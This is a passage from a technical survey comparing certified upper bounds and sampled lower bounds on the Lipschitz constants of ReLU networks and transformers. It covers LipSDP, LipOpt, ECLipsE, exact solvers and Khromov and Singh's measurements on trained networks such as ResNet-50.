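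Numerical tolerance also limits how exact these constants are. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that their linear-programming solver, with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$, may in rare cases accept a set of constraints that no input satisfies. The reported constant can then be larger than the true one, which leaves it valid as an upper bound but useless as a proof that a certificate is loose.

### How large a network exact methods can handle

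The largest network in the result tables for LipMIP and LipBaB has 90 hidden neurons. The MNIST networks have 60 hidden neurons but far more inputs, and their exact Lipschitz constants apply to small balls around single points. LipMIP's running time had a mean of 69 seconds and a standard deviation of 70 seconds.

The number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs has at most

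$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

linear regions. With 1,000 neurons and two inputs, that is about 500,000, which a computer can check one by one. With 784 inputs it is close to $2^{1000}$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this dependence on $d$ is hard to avoid. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, enumeration is essentially the best possible approach for networks with one hidden layer.

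A network with one hidden layer is a convex function when all its output weights are positive. Its Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm is then the length of the longest vector formed by adding some of the rows of the first weight matrix, each multiplied by its output weight. Biases do not affect this maximum, because the neurons in the longest sum are exactly the ones that are on far out in the direction of the sum. A certificate that computed this maximum exactly would therefore have no slack. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that computing the constant is still hard, and it cites exact algorithms whose running time grows as $n^{d-1}$.

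Sometimes a method that needs less computation can confirm that its answer is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use semidefinite programming to compute an upper bound near one input, then use the program's dual, a companion optimization problem, to test whether the bound equals the true local constant. Because even this becomes intractable with hundreds of ReLU neurons, they construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

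None of these results measures how loose a certificate is on networks with thousands of neurons. The networks in the two solvers' tables have at most three hidden layers. If the slack in the layer product grew by a factor of about $2\sqrt2$ per hidden layer, as it does in wide random networks, the bound would be about 1,400 times looser at ten hidden layers than at three. Trained networks may not follow this rate, and a ratio of 3 or 11 on a small network is not enough to determine the rate they follow.

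Testing larger networks with a time limit would introduce another bias. The solver finishes soonest on networks with few undecided neurons, where interval certificates are also tightest, so an average over the solved cases would make those certificates look better than they are. Jordan and Dimakis avoided this by running LipMIP without a time limit, which is practical only when every network is small.

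## Comparisons of certified bounds across depth and width

The exact solvers in the previous section handled at most 90 hidden neurons. For larger networks, researchers mostly compare certified upper bounds with one another. This identifies the tightest bound but not how far it lies above the true Lipschitz constant. If the true constant is 1, a bound of 50 is half as large as a bound of 100 but still 50 times too high. Most studies call a bound tight because it is lower than the layer product or the bound from another method. Only the few that also report a lower bound measure a gap ratio.

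### Polynomial bounds with a sampled lower bound

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, tested their method, LipOpt, on a network for MNIST digits with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They first pruned the network by setting the smallest 95 percent of its weights to zero and retraining the rest, which did not change the test accuracy. They bounded the $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8. For a lower bound, they computed the gradient at 50,000 random points around zero and kept the largest norm.

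| Bound | Value | Divided by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 | 1 |
| LipOpt, degree 4 | 88.3 | 1.05 |
| LipOpt, degree 3 | 94.6 | 1.12 |
| Semidefinite relaxation of the same polynomial problem | 98.8 | 1.17 |
| Layer product | 691.5 | 8.21 |

The degree limits how complicated the terms in the certificate may be. At degree 4, the true constant must lie between 84.2, the largest value found by random sampling, and 88.3, the certified bound, so both are within 5 percent of it. Random sampling worked well here despite the 784 inputs, but it fell 42 percent short in Jordan and Dimakis's test on digits.

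One possible reason is that the network may be especially sensitive near zero. The network formula in the paper has no biases, and Latorre and colleagues state their algorithm for ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope reaches its maximum of 1 at zero. In a network without biases, a zero input gives every neuron a pre-activation of zero, so with ELU every slope is 1 there. If the trained network had this form, the samples started near that input. Biases would shift the pre-activations away from zero, and the same search might then do worse.

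Pruning also makes the method computationally feasible. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, a certificate that ignores sparsity needs about 1.5 million terms at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Each missing connection removes products of variables from the polynomial, so a pruned network needs far fewer terms. Deeper networks require more computation because the degree must be at least the number of weight matrices.

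Latorre and colleagues also compared the methods on random networks with one or two hidden layers, averaging over ten networks for each combination of width and sparsity. LipOpt was competitive with the semidefinite relaxation at the lowest possible degree and better in every configuration at one degree higher. They left the layer product off the plots because its values were too large, and left off LipSDP for the same reason on networks with one hidden layer. LipSDP's omission is weak evidence about how tight it is in the $\ell_2$ norm, because converting its bound to $\ell_\infty$ adds slack.

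Tong Chen and co-authors proposed less computationally demanding polynomial relaxations for ReLU networks in 2020. The book *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) compares two of them, HR-1 and HR-2, with LipOpt. On random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, HR-2 gave much tighter bounds than LipOpt at degree 3 and took less time, in all but one sparsity setting. LipOpt at degree 4 was tighter than HR-2 but slower, and it ran out of memory as the number of connections grew. On networks with layers of 40, 40 and 10, HR-1 was between LipOpt at degree 3 and degree 4 in both tightness and time.

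The book also tests a trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, where LipOpt ran out of memory even at degree 3. The comparison there includes a sampled lower bound. Polynomial bounds therefore have the best-documented gap ratios, but these ratios come from networks with few layers and, at the higher degrees, few connections.

### LipSDP on deep and wide networks

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with other methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and test accuracies above 97 percent. With one free weight per neuron, LipSDP gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and CPLip. CPLip, a method by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet, treats activation functions as averaged non-expansive operators, which never increase distances. Its running time grows exponentially with depth.

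Fazlyab and colleagues judged tightness by how far the certified bounds lay from the norm of the product of the weight matrices. As the first section showed, that norm can exceed the true constant, so the study has no valid lower bound.

The largest network in the timing tests by Fazlyab and colleagues had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. LipSDP took 708 seconds on it with one weight per neuron and 216 seconds with one weight per layer. To handle a network this large, they split it into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds. The resulting certificate is valid, but the multiplication introduces the same slack as the layer product at every junction between pieces. If each of the 99 junctions added 10 percent, the final bound would be about 12,500 times larger than without these losses.

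Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, sped up LipSDP without multiplying separate bounds. Each layer in the LipSDP matrix interacts only with its neighbours, so most entries are zero. They prove that the one large matrix condition is then equivalent to a collection of smaller ones, each covering neighbouring layers, so their program, Chordal-LipSDP, returns exactly the same bound as LipSDP.

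"Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks" reports run times for Chordal-LipSDP on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers and 10 to 50 neurons per layer. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not necessarily at 10 layers or fewer, where the overhead of handling many small matrix conditions can outweigh the benefit. The paper compares the bounds themselves only with the product of the layers' norms and with CPLip.

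Comparing a certificate with the layer product may reveal little about how close the certificate is to the true Lipschitz constant. In wide random networks with mean-zero normal weights, each square weight matrix makes the layer product looser by a factor of about $2\sqrt2$. A network with 50 layers has 48 square matrices, so its layer product would be about $5\times10^{21}$ times the true constant. This estimate is rough because the theorems need far wider networks than these. Even so, a certificate could be a billion times smaller than the layer product and still be far above the true constant.

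### Figures that used the invalid coupled variant

As the first section explained, Pauli and colleagues disproved LipSDP-Network, the variant that couples pairs of neurons. A ReLU version of their counterexample makes the error easier to see:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-1-x).$$

The two neurons differ only in their biases, so both pre-activations change by the same amount when $x$ moves. The coupling constraint wrongly implies that the two outputs also change by the same amount, and therefore that their difference is constant. The program then certifies a Lipschitz constant of zero, but the difference has slope −1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, where only the first neuron is on.

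The coupled program still allows every slope to be 1, so its bound is never below the norm of the product of the weight matrices. In the counterexample this norm is 0. Fazlyab and colleagues observed that the fully coupled bounds nearly equal this norm and took this closeness as a sign of accuracy, but the true constant may be higher than the norm.

Several published figures depend on the coupling:

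- Fazlyab and colleagues plotted the LipSDP-Network bound for a random network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, while coupling more and more pairs of neurons. Their MNIST comparison with five hidden layers and their timings by width and depth use the valid variants.
- Xue and colleagues varied a parameter $\tau$ that sets how far apart two coupled neurons may be. The bound fell by at least a factor of ten as $\tau$ grew. They later added a footnote that only $\tau=0$, which has no coupling, generally gives a certificate. The proof that their program matches LipSDP still holds, as do the timings.
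- The comparisons of Jordan and Dimakis and of Piat and colleagues in the previous section also used LipSDP-Network.

In a table of only upper bounds, an invalid bound looks like a tighter one, but a lower bound above the supposed certificate would reveal the error.

### ECLipsE and the cost of depth

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) replaces LipSDP's single large semidefinite program with a small one for each layer. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that this reduces the number of operations from order $n^4m^4$ to order $nm^4$. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula instead of a solver and takes on the order of $nm^3$ operations.

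They tested both on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, and scaled each weight matrix to a random norm between 0.4 and 1.8. The time limit was 15 minutes. The table gives results for 80 neurons per layer, and its layer counts include the output layer.

| Layers | ECLipsE ÷ layer product | ECLipsE-Fast ÷ layer product | ECLipsE time | ECLipsE-Fast time | LipSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
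| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.4 s | 0.004 s | 8.8 s |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 28 s | 0.05 s | 303 s |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 82 s | 0.09 s | over the limit |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 157 s | 0.14 s | over the limit |

ECLipsE's bound was within about 1 percent of LipSDP's wherever LipSDP finished. ECLipsE's advantage over the layer product grows with depth and shrinks with width. At 50 layers, its bound was 38 percent of the layer product with 20 neurons per layer, 72 percent with 100 neurons and 77 percent with 200. With 300 neurons, ECLipsE needed more than 30 minutes. ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 neurons per layer in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9 percent below the layer product.

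On trained MNIST networks with three layers and 100 to 400 neurons, ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and the two valid LipSDP variants gave very similar bounds, and ECLipsE-Fast was by far the fastest.

The comparison also included LipDiff, a 2024 method that solves a related problem by gradient steps on graphics processors. Its bounds were above the layer product on all the random networks with 20 or more layers, in one case by a factor of 2.6 million.

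### What the ECLipsE results imply about the true constant

Xu and Sivaranjani report no lower bound, but their tables imply one for the networks with a single hidden layer. LipSDP-Layer, the variant with one weight per layer, uses only the sum of the neurons' slope inequalities, $\Delta z\cdot(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge0$. This inequality places the activation change $\Delta z$ in a ball centred at $\Delta v/2$ with radius $\|\Delta v\|/2$. Therefore

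$$\|W_2\Delta z\|\le\tfrac12\|W_2\Delta v\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|_2\,\|\Delta v\| .$$

Let $P$ be the layer product and $B$ the LipSDP-Layer bound. With a single quadratic constraint, the semidefinite program returns exactly the largest sensitivity that the constraint allows. Since $\Delta v=W_1\Delta x$, it follows that

$$B\le\tfrac12\big(\|W_2W_1\|_2+P\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|W_2W_1\|_2\ge 2B-P .$$

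For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, half of $\|W_2W_1\|_2$ is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table gives this bound, computed from the published values.

| Neurons | Layer product $P$ | LipSDP-Layer $B$ | $2B-P$ | LipSDP, one weight per neuron | CPLip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.020 | 0.938 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.469 |
| 40 | 0.952 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.432 |
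| 60 | 1.433 | 1.319 | 1.205 | 1.207 | 0.660 |
| 80 | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.403 |
| 100 | 1.046 | 0.965 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.483 |

The LipSDP bound with one weight per neuron is never below $\|W_2W_1\|_2$, and its values match $2B-P$ to within 0.002. On these networks, the bound therefore equals $\|W_2W_1\|_2$ apart from rounding. The true Lipschitz constant is at least half of this norm, so the gap ratio is at most about 2.

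The match also suggests that the networks are unusually easy to certify. If some neurons pushed the output slope in the opposite direction from the rest, turning them off would raise the relaxed maximum above $\|W_2W_1\|_2$, and LipSDP's bound would rise too. About half the neurons would do this if the weights were independent with mean zero. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the weights as normally distributed and do not give the mean, but their results look like those of mostly positive weights.

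The same explanation fits the deep networks. If each layer is an $N \times N$ matrix with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers overlap by about $1-1/(3N)$. At 80 neurons, 98 extra layers should then lower the ratio of the bound to the layer product by a factor of 0.66. In the ECLipsE tables the ratio falls from 0.84 at two layers to 0.56 at 100, a factor of about 0.67.

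If all the weights are positive, every neuron is active for large positive inputs. The Jacobian there is the product of the weight matrices, so LipSDP's bound would be exact for the networks with one hidden layer. The test networks would resemble the aligned networks of Piat and colleagues, for which the layer product is also nearly exact. The results would be weak evidence about trained networks or random networks with mean-zero weights.

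The CPLip column contains an error, so it doesn't support Xu and Sivaranjani's statement that CPLip gives the most accurate estimates on the smaller networks. CPLip's assumptions also cover the identity as an activation function, which turns the network into the linear map $W_2W_1$, so a valid CPLip bound can't be below $\|W_2W_1\|_2$. At 80 neurons this norm is at least about 0.737, but the table gives a CPLip bound of 0.403. The published CPLip values are half the LipSDP-Layer values, apart from rounding, for the deeper networks as well, probably because the computation is missing a factor of 2.

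### Closed-form bounds

Any set of neuron weights that satisfies LipSDP's matrix condition gives a valid bound, and the solver looks for the set that gives the tightest one. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the layer product and ECLipsE-Fast each correspond to one choice of these weights. ECLipsE-Fast chooses each layer's neuron weight without using the next weight matrix, so its choice is generally not the best. Syed and Hu therefore multiply this neuron weight by a free factor $c$ between 0 and 2, where $c=1$ gives ECLipsE-Fast.

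The two small networks from the first section show the effect. For the absolute-value network, the formula gives $\sqrt{2/c}$. For the identity network, it gives

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{c\,(2-c)}} .$$

At $c=1$ the bounds for the two networks are 1.41 and 2. As $c$ approaches 2, the first bound falls to the true constant, 1, while the second grows without limit, so no single value of $c$ suits both networks.

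Syed and Hu also derive formulas that give each neuron its own weight. One of them uses sums of absolute matrix entries instead of singular values, so it needs less computation on very large layers. Because nobody can tell in advance which formula will be tightest, Syed and Hu combine the formulas, and they report consistent improvements over ECLipsE-Fast.

No formula with a single number per layer can beat LipSDP-Layer, and in the ECLipsE tables ECLipsE-Fast was within 1 percent of LipSDP-Layer wherever both finished. In those cases, a better choice of the factor $c$ alone could therefore tighten the bound by at most about 1 percent. Larger gains require separate weights for the neurons. At 20 layers of 80 neurons, the bound from LipSDP with one weight per neuron was 13 percent below that from ECLipsE-Fast. None of these formulas can go below LipSDP itself, so they all keep its slack from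 biases and unreachable activation patterns.

Searching for diagonal scaling factors between layers, as described in the theory section, can also lower the layer product. But the rescaled product allows any activation slopes between −1 and 1, so it does not use the fact that ReLU slopes are never negative. For the absolute-value network, the best scaling still gives 2, while LipSDP gives the true constant, 1.

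### Local bounds

Global certificates must allow every neuron to switch on or off. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives each neuron its own range of slopes, based on the inputs in a ball. For the identity network near $x=5$, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so their slopes are fixed at 1 and 0, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.

The method works through the network one layer at a time. It multiplies a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers by the ball's radius to bound how much a neuron's pre-activation can change over the ball. If the pre-activation is 3 at the centre and can change by at most 2, a ReLU neuron stays on throughout the ball, so its slope is fixed. The method then uses this fixed slope to tighten the bounds for the next layer.

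Xu and Sivaranjani report that the local bounds are significantly tighter than global ones and approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrinks. This norm is a valid lower bound, so the gap ratio approaches 1. However, a ReLU network is linear on a small enough ball around almost every input, and the method no longer relaxes anything once it has fixed every slope. Agreement at tiny radii helps check that the method works, but the gap could still be wide at the larger radii needed for robustness guarantees.

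Latorre and colleagues also computed certified local bounds and sampled lower bounds in the same balls. They plotted the bounds against the radius, averaging over 15 random networks for each setting. The certified local bounds were clearly below the global ones, so they could guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same over larger distances.

Bound propagation takes less computation to bound local constants. It computes a range for every neuron and then a range for every entry of the Jacobian, as in FastLip, which the previous section describes. Xu and Sivaranjani's review of earlier work describes two methods that are more advanced. RecurJac, which Huan Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2018, computes upper and lower bounds on the Jacobian. Zhouxing Shi and co-authors (2022) bound the local $\ell_\infty$ constant with a method that can be combined with branch and bound.

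A range for a Jacobian entry gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant only if it excludes zero. If the range is from 2 to 3, the entry is at least 2 at every input in the region, so the local constant is at least 2. If the range is from −1 to 3, the entry could be zero everywhere, so its lower limit of −1 gives no lower bound on the constant. Wider input regions make the ranges wider and so more likely to include zero.

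### The studies side by side

The studies use different norms, networks and computers, so the table does not rank the methods. Its last column shows which studies include a valid lower bound.

| Study | Networks | Norm | Main result | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab and colleagues | MNIST, 5 hidden layers; timings up to 500 hidden layers | $\ell_2$ | LipSDP below SeqLip and CPLip | Other estimates, and the norm of the multiplied weights, which is not a valid lower bound |
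| Latorre and colleagues | Pruned MNIST network, 300 and 100 neurons | $\ell_\infty$ | LipOpt 88.3, layer product 691.5 | **Lower bound**, 84.2, from sampling |
| *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* | Random networks; MNIST network with 500 neurons | $\ell_\infty$ | HR-2 mostly below LipOpt at degree 3 | **Lower bound** from sampling on the MNIST network |
| Xue and colleagues | Random, 5 to 50 layers, 10 to 50 neurons wide | $\ell_2$ | Same bound as LipSDP, faster on deep networks | Other upper bounds |
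| Xu and Sivaranjani, ECLipsE | Random, 2 to 100 layers; MNIST, 3 layers | $\ell_2$ | Within about 1 percent of LipSDP | Other upper bounds |
| Syed and Hu | Feedforward networks | $\ell_2$ | Below ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-Fast, an upper bound |
| Xu and Sivaranjani, ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Feedforward networks, inputs in a ball | $\ell_2$ | Below global bounds | **Lower bound** from the Jacobian at the centre, close only for small balls |

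## Measurements on networks trained without Lipschitz control

Most comparisons in the previous section used random or small networks, and only a few included a lower bound. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Grigory Khromov and Sidak Pal Singh measured upper and lower bounds on networks trained without any penalty or constraint on the Lipschitz constant, including ImageNet classifiers. Their upper bound is the layer product. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs, or over a random subset when the full set would take too long. Both bounds use the Euclidean norm. They chose the simplest bounds because tighter certificates would have restricted them to small datasets.

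### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 weight layers and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Khromov and Singh trained three copies for 90 passes through the data and computed the lower bound on 200,000 training images. The layer product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than this lower bound. Before training, it was already of order $10^{27}$.

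A bound this large gives no useful guarantee. By their figures, the largest Jacobian norm over the whole training set is about 279 for ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. If the lower bound for ResNet-50 is similar, its layer product is about $10^{42}$. A classifier whose top score leads by 10 would then be guaranteed to keep its prediction only within a distance of less than $10^{-41}$, while the smallest possible change to a pixel in an 8-bit image is 1/255 of its range.

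A gap of $10^{40}$ spread evenly over 50 layers is a factor of about 6.3 per layer. Part of the gap comes from the rule for skip connections. If a block computes $x+g(x)$ and $g$ has constant $c$, the layer product uses $1+c$, which assumes that changes in $g(x)$ always point in the same direction as changes in $x$. With $c=1$ in each of the 16 blocks, this rule alone gives a factor of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$.

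Batch normalization, which divides each feature by its typical spread, may widen the gap further. For example, if a convolution multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the normalization multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two layers together change nothing. The product of their norms is still 100.

In their product, Khromov and Singh use a factor of 1 for max-pooling, which is right when the pooling windows do not overlap. In ResNet-50 they do overlap, and one value can be the largest in four windows, so the correct factor is 2. The difference is negligible next to $10^{40}$, but it means the published product is not strictly a certificate.

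The lower bound requires far more computation than the layer product. Computing it on all of ImageNet would require about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that doing this for a single stage of training would take almost as much computation as the whole training run.

### How the gap changes during training

Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset with ten classes and 40 numbers per input, and found that both bounds grew throughout training. At width 256, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 and the layer product by a factor of 66. At width 65,536, the lower bound grew by a factor of 40 but the layer product by a factor of only 10.

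Khromov and Singh describe the bounds as drifting rapidly apart. The difference between them did grow rapidly, but the gap ratio rose by only about 5 percent at width 256 and fell to a quarter of its starting value at width 65,536.

If the networks began with PyTorch's default random weights, whose variance is $1/(3n)$ for a layer with $n$ inputs, the norm formula from the theory section gives an initial layer product of about 1.4 at width 256 and 14 at width 65,536. The initial Jacobian norm at a typical input is about 0.35 at both widths, close to the 0.369 that Khromov and Singh report for one narrow network. During training, the gap ratio would therefore stay near 4 at width 256 and fall from about 40 to about 10 at width 65,536.

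Khromov and Singh also fitted power laws to the later part of training and to experiments that varied depth or the amount of data. An exponent of 0.5 means that the bound grows as the square root of the quantity varied. Subtracting the lower bound's exponent from the upper bound's gives the exponent of the gap ratio.

| Quantity varied | Network | Layer product | Lower bound | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
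| Epochs | Fully connected, MNIST1D, cross-entropy | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Epochs | Fully connected, MNIST1D, squared error | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Epochs | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Epochs | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.32 | 0.49 | 6.83 |
| Hidden layers | Fully connected, after training | 3.33 | 2.03 | 1.30 |
| Hidden layers | Fully connected, before training | 0.30 | −2.52 | 2.82 |
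| Training samples | Fully connected, after training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

On the small networks, the gap ratio changed slowly late in training, and on the convolutional network it shrank slightly. ResNet-50 is the exception. Between epochs 60 and 90, the fit implies that its layer product grew about 19-fold while its lower bound grew by about a fifth.

Khromov and Singh also offer a theoretical explanation for the growth, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that is proportional to the number of training steps. The derivation has a gap, because it bounds the output difference between any two inputs by a constant $K$ times $r$, the largest distance between two inputs in the domain. A Lipschitz bound would need $K$ times the distance between those two inputs. A function that jumps by $Kr$ between two almost identical points can satisfy their inequality and still have a very large Lipschitz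 constant.

### Depth, data and training choices

The depth experiment used one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons. The fits imply that the gap ratio grew by a factor of about 13 from two to five hidden layers in untrained networks, and by about 3 in trained ones. The theory for wide random networks predicts a factor of $2\sqrt2$ per added layer, or about 23 for three layers, which is of the same order as the growth in untrained networks and much larger than the growth in trained ones.

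The power law cannot hold for all much deeper networks. With an exponent of 1.3, going from five layers to 50 would widen the gap only 20 times, far too little to reach the gap of $10^{40}$ for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also has a different architecture and dataset, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

More training data also widened the gap, but only slightly. The fit implies that going from 100 to 4,000 samples multiplies the gap ratio by about 1.8.

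Networks trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, had much higher bounds than networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The difference remained when Khromov and Singh compared each network at the end of its training, after 1,100 epochs for Adam and 83,000 for gradient descent. They suggest that Adam moves the weights further from their starting values.

The choice of loss mattered less. Squared error gave slightly lower bounds than cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Squared error pulls the scores towards fixed targets of 0 and 1, while cross-entropy can keep falling as the scores grow.

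Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, both lowered the largest Jacobian norm of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. The decrease with weight decay was somewhat noisy. Jordan and Dimakis found that a weight penalty had the opposite effect on their small problem, so the effect may depend on the task and the strength of the penalty.

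Shuffling more of the CIFAR-10 labels raised the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant as long as the network had enough capacity to memorize the wrong labels. Once there was more label noise than it could memorize, the network learned a smoother function and the lower bound fell again.

### How close the lower bound is to the truth

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is close to the true value and that nearly all of the gap comes from the layer product. They study the *effective* Lipschitz constant, the largest sensitivity over the data distribution and its neighbourhood, which may be smaller than the global constant.

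Their clearest test uses only two input coordinates. They drew 45 points from three overlapping classes and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons until it classified every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 over the training points and 144.2 over a million points covering a square. The layer product was 389.1. If dense sampling found the true constant, the layer product is too high by a factor of 2.7 and the training-point maximum is too low by a factor of 1.06, which together give the gap ratio of 2.9. They attribute the small error at the training points to the shape of the function, which changes fastest near the boundary between classes, where some of those points lie.

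They repeated the dense sampling on a square twice as wide and got the same maximum, 144.194. This adds little if the network had no biases, as their description of their fully connected networks states. The Jacobian of a ReLU network without biases depends only on the direction of the input, and the first square already covered every direction in the plane. Its maximum is therefore probably very close to the global Lipschitz constant. Directions can be sampled this densely in two dimensions, but not with 150,528 inputs.

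For the larger problems, Khromov and Singh searched near the data in several ways:

- **Mixtures of inputs.** On MNIST1D they added a million weighted averages of pairs of samples to the original data. The largest norm stayed much closer to the original lower bound than to the layer product. On ImageNet they took the 1,000 images with the highest norms for ResNet-18 and averaged them in pairs, which shifted the distribution of norms upwards by less than a factor of 2.
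- **Adversarial examples.** On six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, changing the images to fool the network moved the largest norm by between −6 and +4 percent.
- **Noise.** Adding random noise to MNIST1D inputs did not change the lower bounds significantly.
- **Subsampling.** For ResNet-18, random subsets of 200,000 ImageNet images gave a maximum that was on average 10.5 percent below that of the full training set.

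The subsampling test also suggests that the training-set maximum is a little too low even for ordinary photographs, since doubling the subset from 100,000 to 200,000 images raised the maximum by about 14. If every further doubling added another 14, a thousand times more photographs would raise it from 279 to about 420, a negligible increase compared with the gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

None of these tests searches hard for steep regions far from the data. The adversarial attack maximizes the classification loss rather than the Jacobian norm. Mixtures stay between the original images, so a steep region beyond them goes unnoticed. For example, let $u$ be a direction in input space and $c$ a number larger than $u\cdot x$ for every training image $x$. Add to one of the scores the function

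$$M\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x-c)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x-c-1)\big].$$

It is zero on all the images and on every mixture of them, because an average of numbers below $c$ is also below $c$. Beyond $c$ its slope is $M$ times the length of $u$, which can be made as large as we choose. The tests on mixtures would give the same results as before, although the Lipschitz constant could now be close to the layer product.

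No experiment shows that training creates such regions, but the training loss does not rule them out. Even so, the gap of $10^{40}$ probably comes mostly from the certificate, because the layer product is already exponentially loose for random fully connected networks, and sampling came within a factor of 2 of the exact constants of small networks. Only a tighter certificate for ResNet-50 could prove this, and Khromov and Singh leave comparisons with tighter upper bounds to future work.

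The lower bound is adequate for its intended use, comparing how smoothly different networks fit their data. However, it gives no robustness guarantee, even near the data, as explained in the section on search.

### Width and the interpolation threshold

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, an image collection like CIFAR-10 but with more classes. The lower bound and the layer product both rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, a size called the *interpolation threshold*, and then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent.

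Their CIFAR-10 networks were trained on 50,000 images, so the expected threshold is at about 50,000 parameters, between widths 11 and 12. In one run at each width, the lower bounds were 148 at width 5, 634 at width 7, 756 at width 10, 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman observed the same pattern in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023). They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s without batch normalization, weight decay or other explicit regularization, with up to 20 percent of the training labels wrong. The layer product and their "empirical Lipschitz constant", the root mean square of the Jacobian norm over the training images, both peaked near the interpolation threshold. The empirical constant also peaked there on test images and on random noise far from the data. Because it is an average, it cannot exceed the largest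 Jacobian norm, so it is a valid lower bound but a weaker one than that norm.

Gamba and colleagues also derive a link between sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the weights. Let $W_1$ be the first weight matrix and $\delta$ the derivative of an output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The derivative with respect to the input is $W_1^\top\delta$, while the derivative with respect to $W_1$ is $\delta x^\top$, whose norm is $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$. Therefore

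$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\| .$$

If a trained network's output changes little when its weights change slightly, it must also change little when the training inputs change slightly. The inequality behind this applies at one input at a time, so it bounds the averages that Gamba and colleagues measure but not the Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

They suggest that the peak in the layer product means that the global sensitivity also peaks. This is plausible, but peaks in the upper and lower bounds do not prove that the true constant between them peaks. In the CIFAR-10 example, the true constant is at least 756 at width 10. Showing that it is smaller at width 40, where the lower bound is 106, would require a certified upper bound below 756, or less than about 7 times the lower bound.

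The layer product can rise again past the threshold. Khromov and Singh saw this at large widths on the fully connected networks for MNIST1D, and they suggest a link with a second peak in the test loss. A simpler possible explanation is the random starting weights. With PyTorch's default initialization, the norm of the first weight matrix grows like the square root of the width, while the Jacobian norm at a typical input hardly changes. For very wide networks, the gap ratio would then grow with width only because the certificate does.

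### Transformers without a global bound

For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds because of self-attention. A self-attention layer replaces each element of the sequence, or token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The standard version computes the weights by applying a softmax to the dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this standard layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm.

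Their proof is easiest to follow when every token is a single number. The output for token $i$ is

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a nonzero constant set by the layer's weights. If $x_i=0$, every product $x_ix_j$ is 0, so all $N$ tokens get the same weight, $1/N$. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is then $1/N$ plus $a$ times the variance of the tokens. Nothing limits the variance, so nothing limits the derivative.

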